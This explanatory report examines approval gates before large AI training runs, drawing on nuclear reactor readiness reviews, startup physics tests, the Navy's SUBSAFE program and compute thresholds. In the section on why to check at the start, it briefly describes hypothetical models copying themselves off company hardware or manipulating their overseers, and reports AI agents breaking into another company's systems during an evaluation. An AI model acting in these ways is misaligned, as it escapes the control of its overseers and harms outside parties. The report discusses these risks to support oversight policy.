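# Authorizing large AI training runs before they start

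## What a launch gate is and how a large training run starts

A launch gate is a point before an AI training run where work stops until a named authority gives written permission to proceed. A training run is a planned stretch of computation that produces a model or further trains an existing one. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Under the proposal, developers could not begin a run of that size until specific people had checked a list of conditions and signed. The conditions might include protection against theft of the model and a written plan for halting the run. Nuclear reactor operators need similar permission before starting a reactor, and several writers on AI policy have asked for something like it for training runs.

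*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, an essay on how AI companies might proceed safely, describes a process in which decision-makers ask, each time they raise the capabilities of their systems, whether the next generation is safe to run. A launch gate makes that question compulsory, makes a named person responsible for the answer, and blocks the run unless the answer is yes. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that company's safety policy, objects that the policy treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt symmetrically. It proposes requiring several groups to sign off before development continues past a checkpoint, so that any one of them could stop it.

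### The stages of a run

Work on a large model starts with small ones. Engineers train a series of pilot models on the planned recipe, each with a small fraction of the final computing budget, to compare design choices and estimate how the full-sized model will turn out. They count the computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. (Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with it.)

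Pretraining comes next. The model works through a very large body of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He argues that the many other techniques in AI mostly harness the intelligence this process produces.

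Engineers follow progress through the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data that they kept out of training. For a held-out text of *n* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

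Small differences in loss matter a good deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed dataset drawn from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Such figures are hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models better.

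A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the compute, data and model size that go into a run. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no amount of scale removes. Engineers estimate the constants from the pilot runs, then put in the *N* and *D* of the planned model and read off an expected loss before they have trained it. The cost of the run follows from the same two numbers, because standard training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2×10^26 FLOP. (In designs that switch on only part of the model for each token, only the active parameters count.)

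During pretraining, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that engineers can test, resume from or return to. If a chip fails or somebody halts the run, the company loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Developers then refine the model, usually in two stages, according to *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026). They first train it on specialized, textbook-quality data, then turn it from a raw text predictor into an assistant that reasons and uses tools. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often as an agent with access to software tools, and receives a reward for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems and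 write code, and also to be honest and harmless.

The reinforcement learning stage can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Approval based on a scaling law therefore accounts for only part of what the finished model will be able to do.

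Testing overlaps with all of this, since evaluators can examine any checkpoint, but the fullest tests require the finished model. The company's staff often start using the model before release, sometimes for research into its successor. Public release comes last, and some models are never released.

### When money and machines become committed

A worked example helps to fix the scale. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the run keeps the chips at 40 percent of that maximum, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The run then lasts

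$$\frac{2\times10^{26}}{100{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4}=5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 58\ \text{days}$$

That is about 139 million chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of a chip-hour at $2.74 in completed rentals and a median of $3.53 in advertised rates. At the lower price, the run costs $6.6 million a day and about $381 million in total. At the advertised price, the total is about $490 million. A buyer of 100,000 chips is unlikely to pay the list price, so the lower figure is the better estimate. Neither total covers the pilot runs, staff, data or any later reinforcement learning.

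This is a large run by 2026 standards. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports the company's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. According to a reply in the thread, the very largest Claude models may still have used more.

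The cost looks smaller next to the developer's whole budget. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The example run would cost about 4 percent of that.

A company has usually decided to spend the money before pretraining starts, because it has already bought or leased the chips. If this run does not use them, another job probably will. Starting the run commits 100,000 chips to one model for two months. If the run is refused the day before it starts, the company loses the work it put into pilot runs and has to do some rescheduling. By day 29, it has put about $190 million of computing into a half-trained model.

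Each week of review costs $46 million if the chips stand idle, which is a good reason to review early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes early review a principle. Developers would model the risks, decide how much risk to tolerate and predict the necessary safeguards before the final training run, leaving for later only the measurements that need the model itself. Under the framework, a developer that cannot achieve the controls its risk limits require would pause development until it can.

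### Why check at the start

The main argument for a gate at the start is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. A trained model is a file of parameters, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that an outsider could steal the weights of a model in internal use, or the developer's own people could misuse it. She adds that a sufficiently powerful model might, even before training ends, copy itself off the company's hardware, manipulate the people overseeing it or speed up AI research faster than anyone can follow. Her paper imagines a single AI project controlled by the US government, and she would give its board binding authority over the training of new models.

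These scenarios are hypothetical, and the more dramatic ones depend on abilities that a given model may not have. But there is now some real evidence for the general worry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and use, because a model that practices tasks with software tools is already taking actions during training, before any check at release.

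Another difficulty is that a developer that fails a release check still has the model, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether staff have stopped using it. If the check comes before training, a developer that fails has no model to use. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a system in which a US regulator would authorize each large run before training and certify the model again before deployment. It lists unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, among the five main challenges to such a system. Salvador also expects developers to be more open if they have to seek approval, and the authority would at least learn from an application that a run is planned.

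Refusing a run before it starts also wastes little money, whereas refusing to release a finished model means writing off $381 million of computing in the example. The people deciding will feel pressure from that sum, whether or not it should influence them.

### Why release may be the better place

The opposing view is that most harm comes with use, so the check belongs where use begins. Salvador's own opening story supports this view. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat that its laboratory had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 US law then made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Nobody needed a permit to mix the first batch, because the poison hurt no one until patients drank it. Many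 of the harms people fear from AI, such as email fraud and faked images, also require somebody to use the model.

Reviewers also have much more evidence at release than before a run, when the model does not yet exist and they must rely on forecasts and pilot models. Although Campos and colleagues emphasize early work, they wait until training has begun to measure dangerous capabilities and search openly for unknown ones. Salvador likewise schedules the decisive safety experiments for after training. An early gate may therefore delay harmless runs and let dangerous ones through, and Salvador concedes that a compute threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models.

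A more awkward objection concerns what developers do while they wait. It has come up in the debate over a related proposal by Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that companies would go on discovering better training methods in the meantime and could make a sudden jump once the limit lifted, or once somebody stole the methods. They support the limits anyway, on the ground that a later burst of progress is a net loss only if it outweighs the time gained. The same reasoning applies to any launch gate that holds a run for long. (Pachocki's limits would also need a referee, and Larsen and colleagues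 note that he does not name one.)

The strength of the release view depends on what a model can do before release. It is right for a weak model that sits on a server until customers arrive, where a gate at the start adds burden for little benefit. It looks much less convincing for a model that practices as an agent and then spends months helping the company's researchers. Reviewers can also assess whether the company is ready to hold the model it expects to make before a run starts, then examine the actual model before release. Salvador wants both checks, and Hastings-Woodhouse would require a documented argument for safety before each new stage of development.

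### How far anyone has taken the reactor comparison

Comparisons between AI and nuclear power are common, and most concern the industry as a whole. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* is about nuclear accidents and the public backlash that derailed nuclear energy afterward. US nuclear regulators require plants to keep the risk of deaths from reactor accidents below a set level, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) treats this as a model for making AI developers show that their risks are acceptable. Campos and colleagues borrow probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* looks at research on organizations that must avoid failures, including a nuclear plant, though its author describes it as rough notes from a few hours' reading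 and reports no strong conclusion. Salvador, who gives the most detailed scheme for permission to train, modeled it on aircraft certification.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* comes closest to describing the moment of startup. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing against building superhuman AI. It recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi brought the first reactor to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and let radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes before shutting it down. Another 0.65 percent would have taken the pile to prompt criticality, where the reaction grows far too fast for people to manage. Fermi had predicted what would happen on both sides of that threshold, and he stayed below it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that he could still have been wrong. Their story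 is relevant to whether the people starting a dangerous process understand it well enough to know where to stop, but it doesn't cover who gave permission or on what evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a full step-by-step comparison of a reactor startup and a training run, though the material for one exists. Idaho National Laboratory's *Nuclear Energy*, for example, describes the climb from shutdown to full power as a series of distinct stages, and a training run also has stages. Whether the two sets of stages correspond usefully depends on what reactor operators must show before moving from one stage to the next.

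## How a nuclear reactor is cleared to start

A reactor needs permission at two levels before it runs. The facility as a whole needs permission to begin or resume operating. It gets this permission, which can last for years, after a readiness review, a formal examination of whether the equipment, people and procedures are fit to begin a hazardous operation. Then, at each startup, operators go through a checklist, bring the reactor toward a chain reaction in small steps and compare their measurements with predictions. A proposal to treat AI training runs like reactors could mean copying either procedure, and the two involve different people, evidence and timescales.

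### The readiness review

Private contractors run most of the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department's Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), governs when they may start a facility. It applies to facilities in the top two hazard categories, where an accident could do serious harm well beyond the spot where it happened.

A contractor needs a review before it starts a new reactor or other nuclear facility. It also needs a review before it restarts a facility after a major modification, a shutdown of 24 months, or a closure by a department official for safety reasons. A routine restart after a short interruption, such as maintenance, needs no review if the contractor's approved procedures cover it.

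The process begins when the contractor notifies the department, normally at least 90 days before the review, and submits a review plan. The plan lists the equipment and programs reviewers will examine, the drills and demonstrations they will watch, and the conditions the contractor must meet before the review begins. It must address 14 core requirements, and the contractor must justify any omissions in writing. Some requirements are mundane, such as using only the latest revision of each operating procedure and determining whether any unfinished maintenance could affect operations. Two of the 14 concern the department's own staff and its systems for overseeing the contractor.

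When the department does the reviewing, its head at the site chooses a team leader, who chooses the rest of the team. The leader may not assess work for which he or she is directly responsible, and other members should avoid doing so "to the maximum extent possible." If the contractor assembles the team, no member may do so. The department's team normally spends a week reading documents, a week on site and a week writing its report.

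Reviewers record a finding when a failure to meet a stated requirement is systematic or could have an unacceptable effect on safety. They label it pre-start if the contractor has to correct it for operations to be safe from the beginning, and post-start if it is a longer-term concern. An emergency pump that failed its test would presumably be a pre-start finding, while a weak system for scheduling refresher training might be post-start. The contractor must resolve every pre-start finding before it starts the facility, but needs only an approved plan for correcting each post-start finding.

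The team must conclude in its report whether the facility can start safely. Members who disagree can write a minority opinion. The report then goes to the signing authority, who authorizes the start in a memorandum to the contractor.

The Secretary of Energy, or someone the Secretary designates, must authorize the first startup of any reactor. Most other new facilities on the department's own sites need the signature of the department official who approves their safety documents. After a two-year shutdown or a major modification at one of those sites, a senior official of the contractor can sign, in which case the contractor's own team does the review. A company can therefore modify a reactor, review its own readiness and authorize its own restart. The department's main role in that case is to agree to the review plan beforehand.

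### How the review got shorter

The Department of Energy used to require more of contractors. *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010) provided for a full operational readiness review and a lighter readiness assessment. New facilities needed the full review. A facility returning from a long shutdown or a substantial modification could have the assessment, which ranged from a short checklist to something almost as thorough as the full review. Because officials could adjust the assessment so freely, the department forbade them to create similar procedures under other names.

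The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) merged the full and light versions of the review into one but kept the old system's two rounds of review for most facilities. The contractor first reviewed itself and dealt with the findings. Its managers then certified in writing that the facility was ready, attaching their evidence and a "manageable list" of any pre-start issues still open. The department's team normally began its own review only after receiving this certification.

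In August 2025, the Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2*, or NE O 425.1, abolished the second round of review for facilities under the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, so either the contractor or the department would do the review, but not both. Order 425.1F extended this to the rest of the department a year later. The main differences for facilities in the top two hazard categories are as follows.

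| | 2010 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews before a new reactor starts | Contractor's, then department's | Contractor's, then department's | Department's only |
| Shutdown that triggers a review | 6 or 12 months, depending on hazard | 12 months | 24 months |
| Signer for a new reactor | Secretary of Energy | Senior program official | Secretary of Energy |
| Signer after a long shutdown, on a department site | Senior program official | Senior program official | Senior contractor official |

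(In most cases the official can delegate the signature, and the older orders allowed some extension of the shutdown periods.)

New reactors now go through one fewer round of review, and the most senior official must again sign off. The new order also drops the contractor's written declaration that it is ready, though the contractor must still meet the agreed conditions before the review begins or get approval for temporary substitutes. Dropping the declaration may matter more than it appears to. Managers previously had to commit themselves before the department's team arrived, so the review tested their judgment as well as their equipment. A contractor that declared itself ready and then received a long list of pre-start findings had shown that it could not assess its own readiness.

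The changes were meant to speed up approvals. President Trump had directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three pilot reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of all three reaching criticality by July 4, 2026. The department's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) carries out that instruction and allows a contractor to propose another industry or regulatory standard in place of NE O 425.1. However, it forbids bringing more than a small quantity of nuclear material into a new facility until the review is complete and the signing authority has approved the start.

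Critics thought the changes loosened standards across the whole body of rules. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had shared its new orders with reactor companies before making them public. After the department published the orders, NPR (2026) found that it had cut 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text, including requirements on guards and groundwater. The department replied that sharing early copies was part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety. Idaho National Laboratory's *Modernizing Regulation for Advanced Nuclear Energy* argues that the changes remove unnecessary steps and overlapping rules without lowering standards.

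The pilot reactors provide only weak evidence either way. In June 2026, Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 became the first to go critical before the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) later announced a fourth, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X. Both were zero-power demonstrations, in which the reactor gives off almost no heat. They prove that the faster process can produce approvals on time. But a reactor at zero power barely uses its cooling system, so we can learn little from its success about what a second review might have caught.

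### The finding at Vogtle

A different body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulates commercial power reactors. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024), a survey for Idaho National Laboratory, describes two ways to get its permission. In the older one, a company gets a permit to build and later applies for a license to operate. The newer one combines both in a single license, which lists inspections, tests and analyses and the criteria that the finished plant must meet. Under section 52.103(g) of the commission's regulations, the owner may not operate the reactor until the commission finds that the plant meets those criteria. The commission makes this finding before the owner loads any fuel.

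Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to go through this. It received its combined license in February 2012, and its operator, Southern Nuclear, eventually had to show that it had satisfied 398 items. The commission made its finding on August 3, 2022. Workers loaded the fuel that October, and the reactor went critical in March 2023, after a delay in which testing revealed vibrating pipes in the cooling system. It entered commercial service at the end of July.

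By the time of the finding, the owners of the Vogtle project had spent tens of billions of dollars, so a refusal would have been very expensive. The commission had some protection against that pressure because it had settled the criteria ten years earlier. Its staff only had to decide whether the plant met them, without negotiating what would count as safe enough with a company that had already built it. Making the decision before fuel loading also keeps repairs easy, because workers can still go inside the reactor vessel. Once the reactor has run at power, its fuel and many of its parts are dangerously radioactive.

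### Predicting where the reaction will start

Once the facility has its permission, operators work through a checklist before starting the reactor. Checklists vary from plant to plant, but a typical one for a research reactor has operators confirm that the neutron detectors respond, the shutdown system trips when tested, the control rods move and drop freely, and coolant levels and radiation monitors read normally. They also confirm that enough qualified people are present and that someone has explained the cause of the last unplanned shutdown and dealt with it. Two people may have to initial the same line. Most of this takes an hour or two, and operators repeat it even if they started the same reactor the day before.

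The next step depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away. When *k* is exactly 1, the reactor is critical. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them raises *k*.

Before they move the rods, operators calculate the position at which *k* should reach 1. They usually start from the last startup and adjust for what has changed since. Suppose a reactor was last critical with its rods withdrawn 60 centimeters. During several days of shutdown, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, has decayed away, which adds 0.3 percent to *k*. Cooler water adds another 0.2 percent. If each centimeter of rod travel changes *k* by 0.05 percent, the rods need to come out 10 centimeters less than before, so the predicted critical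 position is 50 centimeters. The operators also have a written range around the prediction, perhaps 44 to 56 centimeters.

If the reactor goes critical at 40 centimeters, or has still not done so at 56, the operators must stop, put the rods back in and find out why. An early start is the more obvious danger, because a reactor with more reactivity than expected could run out of control. A late start also counts as a failure, because either error means the operators do not understand the core. Somebody may have loaded the wrong fuel or misread the temperature. Bays (2025), in slides also titled *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors*, describes the test for a new reactor this way: "We went critical where we said we would."

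The same rule applies to later tests. At the Idaho laboratory, according to Bays and colleagues, staff must pause after any result that misses its acceptance criteria. They then look for the error in the design calculation, the core arrangement, the fuel or the instruments. If they can't resolve it, or if the reactor doesn't match the analysis its approval is based on, they notify the Department of Energy.

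### The 1/M plot

A brand-new core has no previous startup to work from, so its crew needs another way to see criticality coming. They place a small neutron source in the core and count neutrons as they add fuel. Even when *k* is below 1, fission multiplies the source's neutrons by a factor

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

As *k* approaches 1, *M* grows without limit, which makes it awkward to plot. Its inverse, 1/*M*, is much easier to plot because it equals 1 − *k* and falls to zero at criticality. The crew can estimate 1/*M* by dividing the initial count rate by the current one.

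| Fuel elements loaded | Neutrons counted per second | 1/*M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 167 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 250 | 0.40 |

A straight line through these points reaches zero at 50 elements, so the crew expects criticality there. They add only some of the remaining 20, then count again and redraw the line.

Suppose that with 40 elements in place they count 1,000 neutrons per second instead of the 500 they expected. Then 1/*M* is 0.10 instead of 0.20, and a line through the last two points reaches zero at about 43 elements, not the 50 estimated earlier. A crew that relied on the earlier estimate and went straight to 45 would have made the reactor critical while believing it was still five elements short.

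Reactor physicists call a curve that bends downward nonconservative, because it makes criticality look further away than it is. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, produced one when its crew withdrew control rods from a fully loaded core. Bays and colleagues trace the problem to detectors outside the core, whose readings depended on which groups of rods were in and did not show the reactor's true power. The crew discovered this fault because the curve had an unexpected shape, and they responded by restricting how they moved the rods.

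Crews also take precautions in case the plot is misleading. In almost all the reactors in the survey, they loaded fuel with the control rods inserted and withdrew the rods only to take a measurement. All these reactors had detectors sensitive enough to follow the loading and a mechanism that could stop an accidental chain reaction.

### Raising the power

Reaching criticality is an early stage of commissioning. The crew then raises power through a series of hold points, where work must stop until someone authorizes it to continue. Bays gives a general sequence for a new reactor.

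| Stage | What the crew checks |
|---|---|
| Before fuel loading | Rods drop fast enough, coolant does not leak, shielding has no hot spots |
| Fuel loading | 1/*M* curve, and proof that the core stays subcritical until the safety rods come out |
| Zero power | Critical position, strength of each control rod, response to temperature |
| Below about 30 percent power | Even distribution of power, cooling by natural circulation |
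| About 30 to 100 percent | Effect of rising power on the reaction, coolant flow, stability |

The sequence lets the crew test each safety system while power is still too low for anyone's safety to depend on it. If a cooling system performs badly at 20 percent power, they find out while the reactor can still do without it. The tests at each hold point provide the evidence for moving to the next, which no document review could have supplied beforehand.

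For reactors on the Department of Energy's fast pathway, a Joint Test Group directs this work. Under the department's 2025 standard, the group includes members from operations, engineering and nuclear safety, and a representative of the department. The contractor proposes the hold points and the level of approval needed to pass each one, and the department approves both in advance. Once the reactor has completed the program, the contractor can run it within the approved limits without asking permission each time.

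New reactors can behave differently than their designers predicted. Before loading fuel into Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor, its crew found that a flow of helium was too weak to keep the shielding above the core from overheating, and engineers redesigned it. The reactor then needed a different amount of fuel to go critical than its designers had calculated, because their computer models had the wrong figures for impurities in the fuel blocks and graphite. At Superphénix, a very large French reactor, the control rods were significantly weaker than designed. Bays and colleagues record all of these as ordinary lessons of startup testing. The designers were experts working with well-understood physics, and some of them had low-power mock-ups of the core, but they still needed the startup measurements.

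In one of the Japanese tests, the plate supporting the core became much hotter than predicted as power rose. Engineers did further analysis and then raised the temperature limit. They may well have been right, as the original limit could have been too cautious, but they resolved a failed check by changing the limit instead of the plate.

An automatic shutdown system monitors the reactor throughout startup. If power exceeds a set level or rises too fast, the system inserts the control rods within seconds, which is called a scram. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods up, so a loss of electricity also drops them. Operators can scram the reactor by hand, but the automatic system needs no one's approval, and it is the only safeguard described here that still works if everyone who signed off on the startup was wrong.

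### The Navy's reactors and submarines

The US Navy has more experience starting reactors than almost anyone, but it publishes very little about how it does so. The Director of Naval Reactors heads the joint Navy and Department of Energy program for nuclear propulsion. Under the department's Order 425.1F on readiness, the Director decides how to implement the order's requirements for naval reactors, so the program can set its own equivalent of the readiness review.

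In 1953 the naval reactor program built its first reactor, a submarine prototype, on land in Idaho, inside a section of hull. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Reactor Zoo Goes Critical*, it went through the same kinds of startup and safety procedures as earlier reactors at the site and was due to go critical on March 29. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the program, postponed the start for a day because some people he wanted in the control room were missing and others should not have been there. After he changed who was in the room, the reactor went critical shortly before midnight on March 30.

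Rickover had real authority, since he could halt the startup at the last moment for a reason that was on no checklist, but he could also use it to push ahead. That June, the contractor began a 24-hour run at full power, and Rickover suddenly decided to extend it to nearly a hundred hours to simulate an Atlantic crossing and persuade skeptics that nuclear propulsion was reliable. A single strong signing authority can make a gate very effective, but the gate then depends entirely on that person's judgment.

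The Navy built a more impersonal system after the submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep dive following work in a shipyard. All 129 people aboard died. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The flooding probably disrupted electrical equipment and made the reactor shut down automatically (scram), which is the safe response to a fault on land but deprived the submarine of the power it needed to drive itself to the surface. The crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to save it.

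Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a program that certifies submarines. It deals with the hull, not the reactor, and its only two goals are to keep the sea out and to make sure the boat can surface if water gets in. Everything that affects either goal falls inside a defined boundary, including pipes that carry seawater and the system that blows the ballast tanks. Inside that boundary, the Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, which is a statement of fact about an item's quality, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a welded pipe joint, this might consist of a laboratory analysis of the metal, the welder's qualification, an X-ray of the weld and the result of a pressure test. An experienced supervisor's assurance does not qualify. If the records are missing, the Navy treats even a sound joint as uncertified, and the shipyard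 has to test or replace it.

Before a new submarine goes on sea trials, the builder must have this evidence for the design, materials, construction and testing of everything within the boundary. Auditors from Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organization, examine the boat and its records, and the builder must resolve any serious deficiencies they find. The Navy then certifies the submarine for its trials, which include a dive to its maximum operating depth. It grants full certification only if the trials succeed. To keep the certification valid, a shipyard that later opens a certified system, even to replace one valve, must document the work and produce new evidence for whatever it disturbed.

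Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan of Naval Sea Systems Command described SUBSAFE's record to a committee of Congress in 2003. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more by now.

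SUBSAFE does not account for the entire drop in submarine losses. The period before it includes primitive boats from the first decades of submarine service, and better designs, navigation and training would have reduced losses anyway. No one has established why Scorpion sank, so it is unclear whether certification would have saved it. But no certified submarine has been lost at sea in more than sixty years, which is hard to explain if the program made no difference.

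## Which training runs would need approval

The Department of Energy's readiness order applies only to facilities in the top two hazard categories, and a facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds. Officials can therefore tell before a facility starts whether it needs a review. A launch gate for AI also needs a trigger, some property of a planned run that people can check in advance to determine whether the developer needs approval. Most proposals use total compute. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based on pretraining loss. A gate could also depend on the abilities that developers expect a model to have, or on how new their training method is.

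### Total compute

The simplest rule would require approval for any run of more than 10^26 FLOP. That figure comes from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, and the EU's AI Act uses a lower one, 10^25. A developer can work out a run's total beforehand because it knows how many chips it will use and for how long. The 58-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier would need approval, because it would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 29.

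*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the main case for using training compute as the trigger. Compute rises with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Because compute is an imperfect guide to risk, the paper recommends it only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view.

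The alternatives to a filter are unattractive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that evaluating every model for dangerous abilities would ruin many startups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that obviously pose no risk. The article also rejects the number of users and the money spent on a model, which track performance even less well than compute does. (The number of users is no use to a launch gate anyway, since a model has none before it exists.)

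But many of the models that the 10^26 line was meant to cover already fall below it, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan says in his December 4 article that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better model designs, data and training methods, which let a developer get the same result with less computing.

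Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put these gains at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed after *t* years for a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today is

$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(2)=\frac{10^{26}}{36}\approx 2.8\times10^{24}$$

On the example's 100,000 chips, the first run takes 29 days and costs about $190 million. The second takes 19 hours, costs about $5 million, and falls far below the threshold. The sixfold figure is an average and won't hold for every ability, but even a threefold rate would reduce the compute needed to about 10^25 in two years.

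The obvious remedy is to set the threshold low and keep lowering it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, has drafted an international agreement that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends these thresholds because nobody knows how much compute dangerous abilities require. It also allows for algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect. If such progress cuts the compute needed sixfold each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years and seven months, so runs below the ban's threshold could soon match today's frontier.

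A low threshold also covers a lot of harmless work. At the October rental price, 10^22 FLOP costs about $19,000, which a university laboratory could afford. MIRI can accept that burden because it wants a near-total halt. The burden is much harder to justify in an approval system meant to allow most runs, since reviewers would spend their time on small models while developers of large ones waited.

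### What counts as one run

A compute threshold also needs a rule for which training to count together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, saves a checkpoint and stops. A month later it loads the checkpoint and trains for another 9×10^25 FLOP. Each run is below the threshold, but the model has had 1.8×10^26 FLOP of training in total. The developer could also train several specialist models separately and combine them afterward.

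Counting all the compute used to train a model, whenever the training took place, prevents the simple version of this trick. But it also covers small changes to existing models. If a company downloads a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it to answer tax questions, the total is above the threshold. Thousands of companies adapt models this way. Regulators could exempt further training that adds less than, say, 10 percent to the total, but reinforcement learning makes any such exemption risky.

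Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of difficult science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, so this is a best guess. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's training of o1 would probably have qualified for a 10 percent exemption, but DeepSeek's training would have been too large.

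*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued from developments like these that nearly every major AI regulation assumed larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities, and that this assumption was failing because pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits. Pretraining has not stalled since then. OpenAI's training losses have fallen quickly since early 2026, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes as confirmation that pretraining still matters. But Caputo was right that reasoning methods would make pretraining compute a worse guide to what a model can do.

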